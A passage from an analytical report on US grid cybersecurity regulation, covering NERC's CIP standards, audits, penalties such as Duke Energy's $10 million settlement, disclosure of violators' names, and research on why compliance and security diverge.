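CIP-003-11 follows from the 2022 review and is aimed directly at coordinated attacks. Where outsiders can reach a low-impact system over a network, the company will have to:

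- verify the identity of remote users
- protect passwords and other login information while they travel over the network
- detect malicious traffic going to or from the site, and not only traffic from vendors.

*FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that FERC withdrew its own inquiry in 2025 partly because NERC had filed this version. Companies must comply from July 2029, almost ten years after GAO's recommendation. The ten small plants in the example will then be better protected against intruders, but they still won't have a 35-day patch cycle.

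Two members of the public told FERC that the new version was too weak. Tammer Haddad objected that it requires companies to detect an intruder but not to respond within any set time. Michael Ravnitzky worried about lateral movement, in which an attacker breaks into a poorly defended system and uses it to reach a more important one. FERC replied that companies must already have incident response plans for low-impact systems, and that the new controls should make lateral movement harder. It left response times to future NERC guidance, which would not be binding.

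FERC had also asked whether it should order another study, since new threats had appeared after 2022. NERC and the industry's trade associations opposed the idea, saying it would duplicate work already under way, and FERC agreed. FERC cited NERC's January 2026 roadmap for the CIP standards, which covers risks to low-impact systems but does not set a fixed timeline for each recommendation.

FERC estimated that the new controls would cost a small company about $34,000, a little under half of it for paperwork, and described the action required as minimal. This makes a phase-in of more than three years hard to justify for a company with one site, though a utility with hundreds of small substations may need the time.

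### Virtual machines and the cloud

The first CIP standards were written for utilities that ran their software on their own computers, in their own buildings. With virtualization, software runs on a simulated computer that can move from one physical machine to another. This makes it difficult to apply rules that require a company to record the approved setup of each server or draw a perimeter around a group of devices.

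The eleven revised standards that FERC (2026) approved in March 2026 allow virtualization but don't require it. They also allow new ways of tracking changes and security designs that don't depend on a single perimeter. The revisions take effect on July 1, 2028, the start of the first quarter to begin at least 24 months after FERC's order took effect in May 2026. Troutman Energy Report incorrectly gave the date as April. Companies may adopt the revisions as early as late November 2026.

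The revisions also reopened a 2008 argument over exceptions. Some equipment, such as satellite clocks and door control panels, can't meet certain requirements. Until now, a company has had to apply for the technical feasibility exception that survived FERC's 2008 changes. NERC proposed to let companies decide for themselves when a requirement exceeds a system's capability, and to have audits check those decisions. Companies liked the proposal because the current approval process is slow and can delay security improvements.

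FERC accepted the change but objected to its lack of oversight. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria for exceptions, make companies report each one, and send FERC an annual summary. Companies will have more freedom than before, but regulators will know how often they use it.

Cloud computing is a harder problem, and FERC declined to address it in that order. A utility that uses a cloud service doesn't own the computers and may not know exactly where they are. Even if the provider has excellent security, the utility must prove compliance, and it may depend on the provider for the evidence.

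NERC's proposed answer is a parallel set of "100-series" standards. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes the plan as of April 2026. Each existing CIP standard would have a counterpart, and a company would choose which set to follow for each system. The new standards would cover services as well as systems, and they would be outcome-based. For example, a company might have to limit access to people who need it, and would write its own plan for doing so. A separate cloud standard, which NERC had not yet drafted, would divide responsibility between utilities and providers and address data held in other countries.

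Industry's first reactions were mostly favorable, but companies wanted to see examples and draft text. Many own both old and new equipment and could have to run two compliance programs at once. They would also need contracts that require cloud providers to keep records and help with audits, and a small utility may struggle to get those terms from a very large provider.

NERC gave the project high priority and aimed to finish it by the end of 2027. The virtualization standards will have taken four years from filing to taking effect. At that pace, the 100-series would take effect around the end of 2031, unless NERC again lets companies adopt the standards early.

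## How audits and fines work

A regulator can enforce a security rule only if it knows who must follow the rule, can check whether they did, can obtain the evidence, and can punish violations.

NERC registers companies by the functions they perform, and those functions determine which standards apply to them. In February 2026, 480 companies in the western United States were on the register, according to the *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) from WECC, the regional entity for the West. Of these, 365 owned generators and 51 operated transmission systems, and many companies are registered for several functions. WECC expected to add about 150 owners of smaller solar plants and similar generators that May.

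Auditors can check most of the duties because the standards tell companies what to do and what to record. According to Power Magazine, companies learned in their first audits that they needed documented evidence of a process, not just a good description of it.

NERC's Rules of Procedure require registered entities to give accurate information to NERC and the six regional entities. Congress set the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day in 2005, and FERC adjusts it for inflation. As of August 2026, the maximum was $1,584,648, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. The regulator applies the maximum in force when it sets the fine, even if the violation happened years earlier, according to a 2025 FERC rule in the Federal Register. Section 215 requires a fine to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of the company's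 efforts to fix it.

### Audits

Companies that run the grid minute by minute, such as transmission operators and those that balance supply and demand, face an audit at least every three years. Most others used to face one about every six years, but since NERC moved to risk-based monitoring in the mid-2010s, the regional entity has set the interval for each company. It first assesses how much harm the company could do to the grid, given its size and role, and then how well the company catches its own mistakes. The regional entity also uses these assessments to choose which standards the auditors concentrate on, but the company still has to follow the others.

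The regional entity tells a company about a planned audit 270 days ahead and sends a formal notice 90 days ahead. The company then uploads its records to a secure online system, and the auditors examine samples and question staff. Nine months is plenty of time to organize existing records, but if nobody did a required patch review, the company can't honestly produce a record of it.

Audits depend partly on judgment, and practitioners complained to Sahin and colleagues that they were subjective and inconsistent. NERC reviews a sample of audits each year, partly to check whether someone else could reasonably have reached the same conclusions. FERC's staff also conduct a few CIP audits. In fiscal 2025, they found that most procedures at the companies they audited met the requirements, but some possible violations and security risks remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit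 Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

Companies find most violations themselves rather than through audits. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025) shows that the regional entities received 863 reports of possible violations in the first half of 2025, and that companies' own controls had found nearly 80% of them. These figures cover all reliability standards, but the CIP standards account for a large part of the total. In all of 2025, five CIP standards together produced more than 800 violations, while the most-violated planning and operations standard produced 89, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). NERC attributes this partly to how often the CIP standards require companies to act; a company that must review patches every 35 days, for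 example, has at least ten chances a year to be late.

NERC regards a high number of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at catching mistakes. That may well be right, but the 80% is a share of only the violations that somebody found. A company with poor controls will miss its own violations and may go years without an audit, so the worst performers could have few recorded violations.

### One violation from start to finish

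In the earlier example, a company's April 10 patch review was five days late. An employee checking the records in May notices the delay, and the company reports it to its regional entity.

The regional entity first screens the report to check that the company is on the register and that the standard applied to it. It then has to decide how serious the violation was, using two scales that come with the standards:

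- The violation risk factor describes how much harm breaking a requirement could do to the grid. It can be lower, medium or high, and is the same for every company. The patch requirement is medium.
- The violation severity level describes how far this company fell short. It can be lower, moderate, high or severe. A patch review 40 days after the last one is at the lower level, while a gap of more than 65 days is high.

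NERC's original penalty table combined the two scales to give a starting range, which for this violation was $2,000 to $30,000. The full table ran from $1,000 to the legal maximum.

The regional entity also rates the actual risk as minimal, moderate or serious. If no important patch came out during those five days, the risk was minimal. Meanwhile the company mitigates the problem by doing the missing review, finding out why it was late, and making a change to prevent a repeat, such as adding an automatic reminder. The regional entity can then close the case without a fine.

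Suppose instead that the company went over a year without reviewing patches for hundreds of machines, and an auditor discovered this. The company would need a formal mitigation plan with deadlines, and the regional entity would have to approve the plan and later verify that the company had carried it out. The regional entity could also propose a fine. The company could contest the fine at a hearing, and then before NERC and FERC, but companies nearly always settle.

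The two sides negotiate over what should raise or lower the fine. In one settlement reproduced by Certrec, a compliance consultancy, the regional entity SERC raised the penalty because the company's fix for an earlier violation should have caught this one. SERC also gave credit for cooperation and treated the company's compliance program as neutral. Reporting a violation usually helps too, but not if the company is slow to do it. Crowell & Moring's *Delayed Self-Report and Poor Internal Controls Lead to Greater Penalties* (2019) describes an unnamed company that broke the physical security standard for 13 months. NERC gave no credit for the self-report because it came too late, and proposed a fine of $356,000. That is about $900 a day for a violation that posed a serious risk.

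Once the parties settle, NERC has to approve the agreement. It then files a notice of penalty with FERC, and the fine takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it or the company asks for a review. Reviews are rare. The first fine FERC chose to review was an $80,000 penalty against the Turlock Irrigation District in California. NERC filed the notice in November 2009, and FERC upheld the fine in March 2011, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Issues Order Affirming Proposed Penalty and Providing Guidance in Future Reviews* (2011). A company that loses at FERC can go to a federal appeals court.

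### Lighter tracks for minor violations

Full notices of penalty take a lot of work, and using them for every late patch review would soon create a large backlog. FERC therefore approved two simpler tracks, one in 2012 and one in 2015. There is also a short form of the notice of penalty.

| Track | Level of risk | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance exception | Minimal | The company fixes the problem and pays no fine |
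| Find, Fix, Track and Report | Minimal or moderate | The company fixes the problem and pays no fine |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | Mostly moderate | An entry in a monthly filing to FERC, with a small fine or none |
| Full notice of penalty | Mostly serious | A detailed filing to FERC, usually with a fine |

In the first half of 2025, less than 10% of the violations that NERC and the regional entities processed posed a moderate or serious risk. The rest were candidates for compliance exceptions. So most companies that break a CIP requirement pay no fine, although they must fix the problem. Every year, NERC and FERC staff check a sample of cases on the two no-fine tracks to see whether the regional entities are using them for violations that deserve harsher treatment.

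This seems a sensible trade, because a company that expected a fine for every small lapse would have less reason to look for lapses or report them, and the regional entities depend on companies to do both. Companies also tend to fix violations fairly quickly. In the five years to mid-2025, they finished about 80% of completed mitigation within six months of reporting the violation. The backlog of cases fell by nearly half in 2025, and MRO, the regional entity for much of the Midwest, says a pilot program has cut the time for minimal-risk cases further.

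### The $10 million penalty

In January 2019, NERC filed a notice of penalty for $10 million, by far the largest CIP fine until then. The notice did not name the companies, but The Wall Street Journal and E&E News reported that they belonged to Duke Energy, one of the largest utilities in the country.

The settlement covered 127 violations, most of them between 2015 and 2018. They involved both physical and cyber security, including control of staff access and of changes to computer systems. The regional entities rated 13 of the violations as serious, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. The moderate and minimal violations, about nine in ten of the total, might have qualified for a lighter track if handled individually.

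NERC imposed a large fine because it concluded that the violations together posed a serious risk. It reached that conclusion because many had lasted a long time, involved several instances, or repeated earlier failures to put protections in place. It attributed the violations to managers who were not engaged enough in the security program and business units that did not coordinate with each other. As part of the settlement, the companies agreed to involve senior leaders more closely, set up a central department to oversee CIP compliance, and run annual compliance drills.

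Duke's fine averaged about $78,700 for each of the 127 violations. That was about 6% of the legal maximum for one day of one violation, which was about $1.27 million at the time. The maximum total would have been $161 million if every violation had lasted one day, and almost $59 billion, more than twice Duke's annual revenue, if every violation had lasted a year. No regulator would impose a $59 billion fine, and Section 215's requirement of proportion would presumably forbid it. For long violations by a large company, the daily maximum therefore hardly limits the fine in practice, and the amount depends on the regulator's judgment and on negotiation.

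The fine was 0.04% of Duke's 2018 revenue of about $24.5 billion, and about 0.4% of its profit. Legislators who write penalties for AI labs will have to decide whether to cap them at a fixed dollar amount or tie them to revenue.

The $10 million settlement was large by the regime's standards, though. Fines under NERC's enforcement program for every kind of reliability violation totaled about $47.8 million from 2007 to the end of 2016, according to Power Magazine, and this one settlement equaled about a fifth of that. The reforms may also have cost more than the fine.

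Fines have been larger after blackouts. A blackout in September 2011 left more than 5 million people in California, Arizona and Mexico without power for up to 12 hours. The Imperial Irrigation District, a much smaller utility than Duke, settled for $12 million and Arizona Public Service for $3.25 million, according to National Law Review's *FERC Approves $12 Million Settlement for Reliability Standards Violations of Imperian Irrigation*. The 127 violations caused no outage, so NERC was fining the companies for a risk, which is harder to put a dollar value on than an actual blackout.

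### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

NERC no longer publishes CIP fines, so nobody outside the regime can say what the largest ones were in 2025 and 2026. The public fines are mostly small and concern other reliability standards. In January 2025, FERC let stand a $150,000 fine against a company that had the wrong figures for how much power its equipment could safely carry (Mann, 2025, *FERC Upholds $150K Penalty for Facility Misratings*). A year later, American Electric Power and Springdale agreed to pay a combined $180,000 for violations that included breaking the rules on protective relays, the devices that detect faults on the grid (Mann, 2026, *AEP, Springdale to Pay $180K in NERC Penalties*).

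FERC staff investigated whether the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had intentionally given WECC false or misleading information during a 2020 audit. According to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025*, the utility agreed in October 2025 to pay $350,000 and file compliance reports for at least two years, without admitting or denying the alleged violations. Baker Botts' *FERC Fines Electric Utility for Providing False Information to NERC Regional Entity* calls this a rare instance of such a penalty.

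Auditors work largely from records that the company supplies, so lying to them undermines the rest of the audit process. A $350,000 fine five years after the audit seems a weak deterrent for a utility that serves the second-largest city in the United States. The publicity may have hurt more, since in this case FERC did name the company.

FERC fines companies far more heavily for manipulating energy markets than for breaking NERC standards. In April 2026 it ordered American Efficient, a company that had collected payments for energy savings it did not cause, to pay a $722 million penalty. FERC's list of its own 2026 penalties, which runs to November, includes no fines for breaking a NERC standard. It does include Rover, a pipeline company that agreed to pay $10 million, the same amount as the grid's record cybersecurity fine, over allegations such as putting diesel fuel in its drilling mud.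 The comparison is a little unfair because FERC leaves most reliability cases to NERC and the regional entities, and because in market cases it can calculate how much a company made by cheating.

FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025) explains that the penalty guidelines for FERC's own investigations can cut the base penalty by as much as 95% if a company reports its violation, cooperates and has a good compliance program. But the courts may limit how FERC imposes fines. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the securities regulator could not seek fines for fraud before its own judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. FERC then canceled a hearing before one of its own judges in a gas market case. American Efficient has asked a federal court to rule that FERC's process has the same defect. FERC answers that the company can have a federal court examine the facts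 afresh before it has to pay. The dispute concerns market manipulation, but a broad ruling against FERC might also make contested reliability fines harder to impose.

### Should the public know who broke the rules?

For most of its standards, NERC names the companies that break them. Entergy, a large southern utility, paid $1.25 million after SERC accused its staff of ignoring high-priority warnings, in one case causing several customers to lose power. RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)* could name Entergy in reporting this.

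For about a decade, NERC treated CIP violations differently, publishing the notices with the company's name and many details removed. A 2018 notice, for example, describes a settlement between WECC and an "Unidentified Registered Entity" over two CIP violations. The public could see the size of the fine and, in general terms, what had gone wrong. People could sometimes deduce or obtain the rest. In 2018, after a Freedom of Information Act request, FERC named Pacific Gas and Electric as the company fined $2.7 million over sensitive data exposed on the internet.

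Michael Mabee, a grid security campaigner, made that request and later asked for many more names. Utilities opposed the requests. In August 2019, two trade groups for publicly owned utilities told FERC that its rules protected the names and that releasing them could endanger the public. Mabee (2019) replied the next day that "the opposite is true".

Utilities argue that naming the violator makes the other details in a notice useful to attackers. An attacker learns very little from reading that an unnamed company failed to patch its systems, but if the notice names the company, the attacker has a target and perhaps a hint about how to get in. Some danger remains even after the company fixes the violation, since a company with a long list of past violations probably has others that nobody has found. Fear of publicity could also discourage companies from reporting their own violations.

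But keeping violators' names secret removes most of the pressure that doesn't come from the fine. Customers can't complain about a utility they can't identify, and investors can't take its record into account. A state regulator considering a utility's request for money to improve security may want to know whether the utility neglected it before. This pressure matters more when fines are small. A headline about 127 security violations would matter more to Duke than a $10 million fine, which is trivial for the company.

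FERC and NERC staff at first mostly favored disclosure. In a joint white paper of August 2019, they proposed that each notice have a public cover letter with the company's name, the standards it broke and the size of the fine, while the details stayed confidential. After hearing from the industry and others, they reversed themselves in a second paper in September 2020, concluding that even this much information could help an attacker and that redacting documents line by line risked revealing sensitive details by mistake. Since then NERC has filed its notices on CIP violations confidentially and has not posted redacted versions, so the public now knows less than it did before the campaign for names began.

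NERC has strong reasons to withhold technical details, but it can do that without withholding everything. It could name a company once the company had fixed the problem, which usually takes months, not years. Attackers might still use the names to find companies with poor security habits. Publishing the number and size of CIP fines without names would reveal even less to attackers, and would at least let outsiders judge how tough the regime is.

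### Who pays in the end

Most US households buy their power from a regulated utility, and a public commission sets the utility's rates to cover its reasonable costs, including security. Federal law lets utilities use their transmission rates to recover whatever they prudently spend on complying with the mandatory reliability standards, and state commissions generally allow the same with retail rates. When the spending is on equipment or buildings, shareholders also earn a return on it. In 2023, FERC issued a rule that offers favorable rate treatment for some security investments that go beyond the standards.

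FERC's accounting rules put fines in a category that utilities normally can't include in rates, so shareholders pay them. This gives an investor-owned utility a good reason to comply even when the fines are small, because customers will cover the cost of a new access control system but not a fine for failing to install one. This arrangement may also encourage utilities to buy more than they need. Commissions are supposed to review the spending for that reason, but this can be hard when the details are secret.

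The incentive is weaker or different for other kinds of company:

- A city-owned utility or a customer-owned cooperative has no outside shareholders. If Los Angeles fines its own customers, in effect, for what its utility's staff told the auditors, the people who pay are not the people who were at fault.
- The nonprofit operators of regional grids have no shareholders either. FERC has said that it will consider case by case whether they may pass fines on to the companies that use their grids.
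- A power plant that sells at market prices has no guaranteed recovery. Its owners pay for both security and fines, unless competitors' costs rise too and push up the market price.

Routine compliance may cost this last group, and small companies generally, more than any likely fine. In 2017, Power Magazine put the typical cost of managing compliance at $40,000 to $50,000 for a small company and hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large transmission company with its own compliance staff.

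At least some of the money from fines also goes back to customers. Fines that FERC imposes itself go to the US Treasury, but a regional entity uses the fines it collects to reduce its budget request for a later year. Electricity customers ultimately fund those budgets through a small charge in their bills. Divided among Duke's roughly 7.7 million electricity customers, $10 million would have been about $1.30 each.

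## Why compliance and security come apart

Auditors check compliance, meaning a company's ability to show that it met each written requirement. Security is the company's actual ability to prevent, detect and survive attacks. The two usually go together, since a company that controls who can log in to its computers will do better both in an audit and against an intruder. But a company can also pass its audits and remain easy to attack, for at least four reasons:

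- The rule may be flawed, so that following it leaves a gap.
- The rule may be outdated.
- Proving compliance may use up time and money that could have gone into security.
- Fear of penalties may discourage people from looking for problems or telling anyone about them.

### Flawed rules

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues examined what would go wrong if an organization did exactly what a security standard required and nothing more. They studied three US standards: the IRS's rules for protecting tax data (Publication 1075), the credit card industry's standard (PCI DSS), and CIP-007-6, the NERC standard that contains the patch rule.

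Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, divided up the work. They read each standard line by line and noted every passage that could cause a security problem if followed literally. They kept an issue only if everyone working on that standard agreed on it, then rated its likelihood and severity. They ended up with 148 issues.

The researchers then showed 49 of the issues, including nearly all the most serious ones, to four outside experts. An expert could confirm an issue, meaning that they had seen the problem in practice, call it plausible, or reject it. The experts confirmed 36 of the 49. (Sahin and colleagues later wrote that experts had confirmed all 49, which is a mistake.)

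| Standard | Controls | Issues found | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| CIP-007-6 | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Only one of the 36 confirmed issues is about the grid, so the study is much weaker evidence against the CIP standards than its totals suggest. Stevens and colleagues considered CIP-007-6 the strongest of the three standards. It had the fewest issues, but it is also the shortest, and it had about as many issues per control as the tax standard.

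The expert who reviewed the grid issues had helped write many of the CIP standards and may have been inclined to defend them. But the expert fairly objected that other CIP standards fill some of the gaps in CIP-007-6, which the researchers had deliberately read on its own.

They rated one of the 21 issues as extremely high risk, four as high, six as moderate and ten as low. Some examples:

- **Testing patches.** CIP-007-6 does not require companies to try out a patch on a test system before installing it on the live one, where a faulty patch could cause an outage. This was the extremely high risk, and the expert called it plausible.
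- **Keeping logs.** Companies must keep security logs for 90 days, but skilled intruders can stay in a network for years before anyone notices. By then the record of how they got in may be gone. The expert confirmed this one, and explained that many grid devices can't store much more.
- **Missing patch sources.** If a product has no source of patches, the company has nothing to install. The expert rejected this as a loophole, because the company must at least show that no source exists, but agreed that such a product would probably stay unpatched.
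- **Factory passwords.** A company may keep a device's original password if the vendor generated a different one for each device. An attacker who worked out the vendor's method, for example that it starts from the serial number, could predict the password.

Seven of the 21 issues involved vague terms such as "when feasible". None of the 21 passages specified who in the company had to do the work. The expert agreed that this lack of assigned responsibility was a real problem and cited Duke Energy's $10 million settlement, where NERC had found confusion about who was responsible for which tasks.

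None of the three standards had a channel for reporting flaws in the standard itself. Stevens and colleagues tried to contact the tax agency nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The credit card council was the most responsive and had already made one of the recommended changes in its next version, which would cover a company's whole network and not just the part that holds card data. The NERC expert promised to raise the findings in future working groups, but the next revision was years away.

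The researchers also approached the US government's main channels for reporting software flaws, but staff there replied that they don't handle flaws in compliance documents. Some staff at the Department of Homeland Security wanted to help until its external affairs office told them to stop communicating. The tax agency had copied much of its standard from older NIST guidance, and NIST offered to use the findings in future revisions. CIP-007-6 is still in force.

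### Twenty-two interviews

Stevens and colleagues studied the text of the standards, while Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 US professionals about their experience with them between May and July 2024. Sahin's team recruited through LinkedIn, industry mailing lists and personal contacts, and asked the people they reached to suggest others. The interviews lasted about an hour and were unpaid.

The participants had worked with the CIP standards for an average of 15 years. Nineteen had implemented the standards at a utility, 11 had helped draft them, 10 had worked as consultants and 8 as auditors. Many had held several of these roles. Two researchers developed a shared list of themes from the transcripts, and each then independently applied it to every interview. Their agreement score was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement, and no new themes appeared after the 14th interview.

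| View | Participants (of 22) |
| --- | --- |
| The standards provide a baseline of security | 22 |
| Preparing for an audit takes a great deal of time | 22 |
| It is unclear which incidents a company must report | 22 |
| Auditors need to know the field well | 20 |
| Most of the standards are very prescriptive | 19 |
| Fines are essential | 17 |
| Consensus drafting is slow | 17 |
| Prescriptive rules can become outdated and insecure | 16 |
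| Some auditors don't understand industrial equipment | 16 |
| Zero tolerance for errors is extremely hard to live with | 14 |
| Fines are too weak to deter some companies | 12 |
| Distrust makes companies reluctant to report incidents | 8 |
| Some drafters have conflicts of interest | 4 |

These counts shouldn't be read as survey percentages, because the questions were open-ended and mostly about difficulties. A participant who didn't mention a problem may still have agreed that it existed. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans toward implementers, who bear the burden of compliance. Only one of the eight auditors had never been an implementer.

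Even with that tilt, every participant valued the standards as a baseline, and most considered fines essential. One called the CIP standards "the best of what is out there". Participants may have been inclined to favor rules they had built careers on, but they also criticized them freely. They wanted NERC to fix the standards, and the interviews contain little support for making them voluntary.

### Outdated rules

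CIP-007-6 requires passwords of at least eight characters that mix three or more types, such as uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits. "Summer24" would pass, while a phrase of six unrelated lowercase words would fail even though it would be much harder to guess. Security experts have moved toward long passphrases, and one interviewee complained that the standard does not allow them.

The standard also requires companies to change passwords on a fixed schedule. Stevens and colleagues criticized a similar rule for tax data because people who must keep changing their passwords tend to write them down and keep them near their desks. The researchers concluded that the rule forced organizations into a worse choice than they might have made on their own.

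Tom Alrich, a CIP compliance consultant, is the Energy Central critic who objects that the patch rule ignores how dangerous each flaw is. In *Why do we need to replace NERC CIP-007 R2?*, published by Energy Central in December 2024, he writes that the rule made more sense when a company could realistically install every security patch. But people identified about 35,000 new software flaws in 2024, up from 29,000 the year before, and at most 6% or 7% of flaws are ever exploited.

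Alrich would let each company decide which flaws to fix first, as long as it used sensible criteria. It could start with flaws that the federal government has cataloged as already being used by attackers, then turn to those with a high estimated chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. A company that installed patches in the order they arrived would be in violation.

The patch rule also doesn't cover dangerous software that no longer gets patches. Microsoft ended regular patches for Windows XP in 2014, and Alrich believes some grid devices still run it. He points out in Energy Central's *NERC CIP needs vulnerability management, not patch management* that a company with such a device can comply fully with the patch rule.

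A better rule may be hard to write, though. In that October 2024 article, Alrich thought it was impossible for the time being, because the main US database of software flaws was in serious trouble and many device makers didn't report flaws at all. One device used in high-security settings had no reported flaws, but a researcher estimated it had at least 40,000. By December, Alrich was urging NERC to start anyway and expected a rewrite of the patch rule and a related rule on system changes to take two to two and a half years.

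NERC is slow to correct outdated rules because it has to take each change through the full drafting process. Five interviewees doubted that standards would still be relevant by the time they took effect. Seven blamed the reliance on volunteers, who have to fit meetings around their day jobs. Six questioned whether drafting teams had enough expertise, and one suspected that utilities send people they can spare. Four described conflicts of interest. One of them, a drafter, had seen small utilities try to keep their own systems out of new standards. Six wanted more utility staff on the teams and fewer vendors. Vendors know the technology, but they may profit from a rule that requires companies to buy it.

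### The cost of proof

The patch rule and CIP-010's rule on system changes require companies to document their compliance device by device, which creates an enormous amount of paperwork. In Energy Central's *Why do we need to replace NERC CIP-010 R1?*, Alrich writes that one utility with high-impact control centers said these two requirements produced half of all its compliance documents, even counting those for standards unrelated to security. Alrich adds that several companies thought half of their CIP paperwork did nothing for security.

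ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) suggests that a company write an eight-part plan for flaws it doesn't patch, starting with a list of them. It also suggests keeping the documents as evidence after the company has removed the flaws and closed the plan. An interview participant who had worked in all four roles complained that vendors often don't distinguish security patches from ordinary updates. Staff have to sort them within 35 days and document that they did. The participant called this "probably the number one, waste of time".

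Audits add to the work. A consultant mentioned a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Sixteen participants said that some utilities take staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare for audits, and ten thought the effort outweighed the security benefit. Nine described mock audits, and six mentioned hiring consultants. The burden also exists outside the grid, where one organization that worked with Stevens and colleagues had assigned a tenth of its workforce solely to compliance.

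This evidence shows that proving compliance is expensive, but not that utilities would be more secure without having to do it. Some of the records are useful, since a company that tracks changes to its systems is more likely to notice one that an intruder made. And money saved on paperwork might not go to security. Alrich (2019), in *There is a solution!*, calls mandatory standards "absolutely essential" because they are the only sure way to get enough money for cybersecurity in almost any organization. He also suspects, from an informal poll, that most spending on CIP compliance has little or no effect on security. If he is right on both counts, utilities fund their useful security work because of the same rules that cause the waste.

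In *How can we effectively regulate grid security?*, Alrich (2018) credited the standards with making the grid much more secure but warned that within a few years people might see them as doing more harm than good. Six years later, he still considered them very effective, but at a huge cost. Alrich helps companies comply with the standards for a living, so he benefits if they survive, though not obviously if they are simplified.

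### Zero tolerance

A company violates the CIP standards if it misses a required check on even one device. One drafter told Sahin and colleagues that "99.9% effectiveness is still non-compliant".

Suppose a company has 1,000 devices and must check each of them every 35 days. It makes about 10,430 checks a year. If it completes 99.9% of them on time, the number it misses is

1,000 × (365 ÷ 35) × 0.001 ≈ 10.4

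The company therefore commits about ten violations a year, or about 31 in the three years between audits. If misses are independent, its chance of a year without a violation is about 1 in 34,000. To have a 50% chance of one, it would have to complete about 99.993% of the checks on time.

In practice, mistakes tend to cluster. An employee who forgets to check one vendor's website misses the patches for every device that uses that vendor's software, and a regional entity may treat this as one violation with many instances. Even so, a large company can run a good program and still break the rules regularly, so a count of violations is a poor measure of security.

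Ten violations lasting one day each could cost the company almost $16 million in fines at the 2026 maximum, but most would probably end as compliance exceptions, with no fine. Under the lighter enforcement tracks, zero tolerance leads to steady administrative work rather than the threat of ruinous fines, because the company must still report each miss, correct it and find some way to prevent a repeat. FERC and NERC seem satisfied with this arrangement. Their review of the two no-fine tracks found no problems, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025).

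A company can't ignore small violations, however, because NERC may judge them serious when taken together, as it did with Duke's. That was reasonable, because a hundred lapses with a common cause are worse than a hundred unrelated ones. But a company can't be sure when NERC will start to see its small lapses as a pattern.

Ten participants wanted NERC to go further and judge a company's security as a whole, allowing for small deviations. NERC could, for example, require 99.5% of patch checks to be on time. That would spare careful companies much of the reporting, but it would also let them choose which 0.5% to skip, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. NERC could avoid that problem by requiring every check and forgiving most misses, though this takes more work.

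### Fear of penalties

Fear of fines can make a utility less secure. The grid expert in the study by Stevens and colleagues said utilities could solve the problem of the 90-day limit by sending their security logs to a central machine. Most were unwilling to, partly because attackers might exploit the additional machine and partly because it would be one more device that could lead to a fine. The credit card standard created a similar incentive. It required auditors to make certain extra checks only if a company had installed particular security tools, so companies without those tools had fewer checks to fail.

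The same expert thought fines discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that takes extra precautions may discover violations it would otherwise have missed, and NERC can fine it even if it reports them. The expert wanted NERC to stop fining companies for violations they report themselves and to give credit to those that help the rest of the industry.

That criticism is only partly fair. It dates from around 2018, when compliance exceptions already existed. Companies also find most of the recorded violations themselves, so fear doesn't stop all self-reporting, though nobody knows how many violations companies find and don't report.

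Fear also affects how people behave in audits. One consultant described playing three auditors in rehearsals, including an overly friendly one who gets employees "talking about stuff they should not be talking about". This is sensible preparation for what another participant compared to a legal proceeding, but it also trains employees to tell auditors as little as possible. Four participants thought some auditors concentrate too much on finding violations. One of them warned that punishing small things makes people want to hide what they are doing.

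Very few companies report cyber incidents. Since January 2021, CIP-008 has required companies to report attempts to break into their more important grid systems, as well as successful attacks. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) counts 16 reports in four years from the whole industry. None involved a "reportable" incident, the standard's term for the more serious kind. The three reports from 2024 describe repeated failed logins and a scan of a control network, and none of the attackers got into a grid system. In 2025 there was only one report, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026).

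One participant told Sahin and colleagues that utilities see hundreds or thousands of attempted intrusions a day, which is hard to reconcile with four reports a year. Fear may partly explain the difference. Eight participants said that companies hesitate to report because they don't trust the authorities or don't know what will happen afterwards, and two of them worried about who would see the information.

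But confusion explains the low number at least as well. All 22 participants complained that the rules don't make clear what counts as an attempt. A failed login might be an attack or an employee who forgot a password, and a company that reported every failed login would make the important cases hard to find. A NERC team has been working since 2023 on a minimum expectation for reporting attempts.

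The reporting deadline may not help either. A company must report within one hour of determining that an attacker has broken in, but many utilities have nobody monitoring their systems around the clock, and the staff they do have will want to stop the attack first. Because the hour starts only when the company makes that determination, it also has a reason to delay making it.

Few of the people interviewed wanted to abolish penalties. Twelve considered the existing fines too weak, and one auditor and drafter wanted more fines. Several ideas would reward good behavior. Auditors can already praise a company that goes beyond the rules, but 12 participants said praise means little without some tangible benefit. Fourteen liked the idea of auditing companies less often if they do well. Audits are expensive, so this would be a real reward, but it should depend on more than a clean record, or it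 will favor companies that don't look for their own violations.

### Would less detailed rules be better?

Alrich proposes rewriting the CIP standards as outcome-based rules, modeled on the supply chain standard, CIP-013. NERC has been moving in this direction for some time. Alrich (2020) dates the last new prescriptive CIP requirement to 2012, and 17 of the interview participants had noticed the same shift.

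Companies with large security teams would probably gain from such rules, and an outcome-based patch rule could also cover the Windows XP machine.

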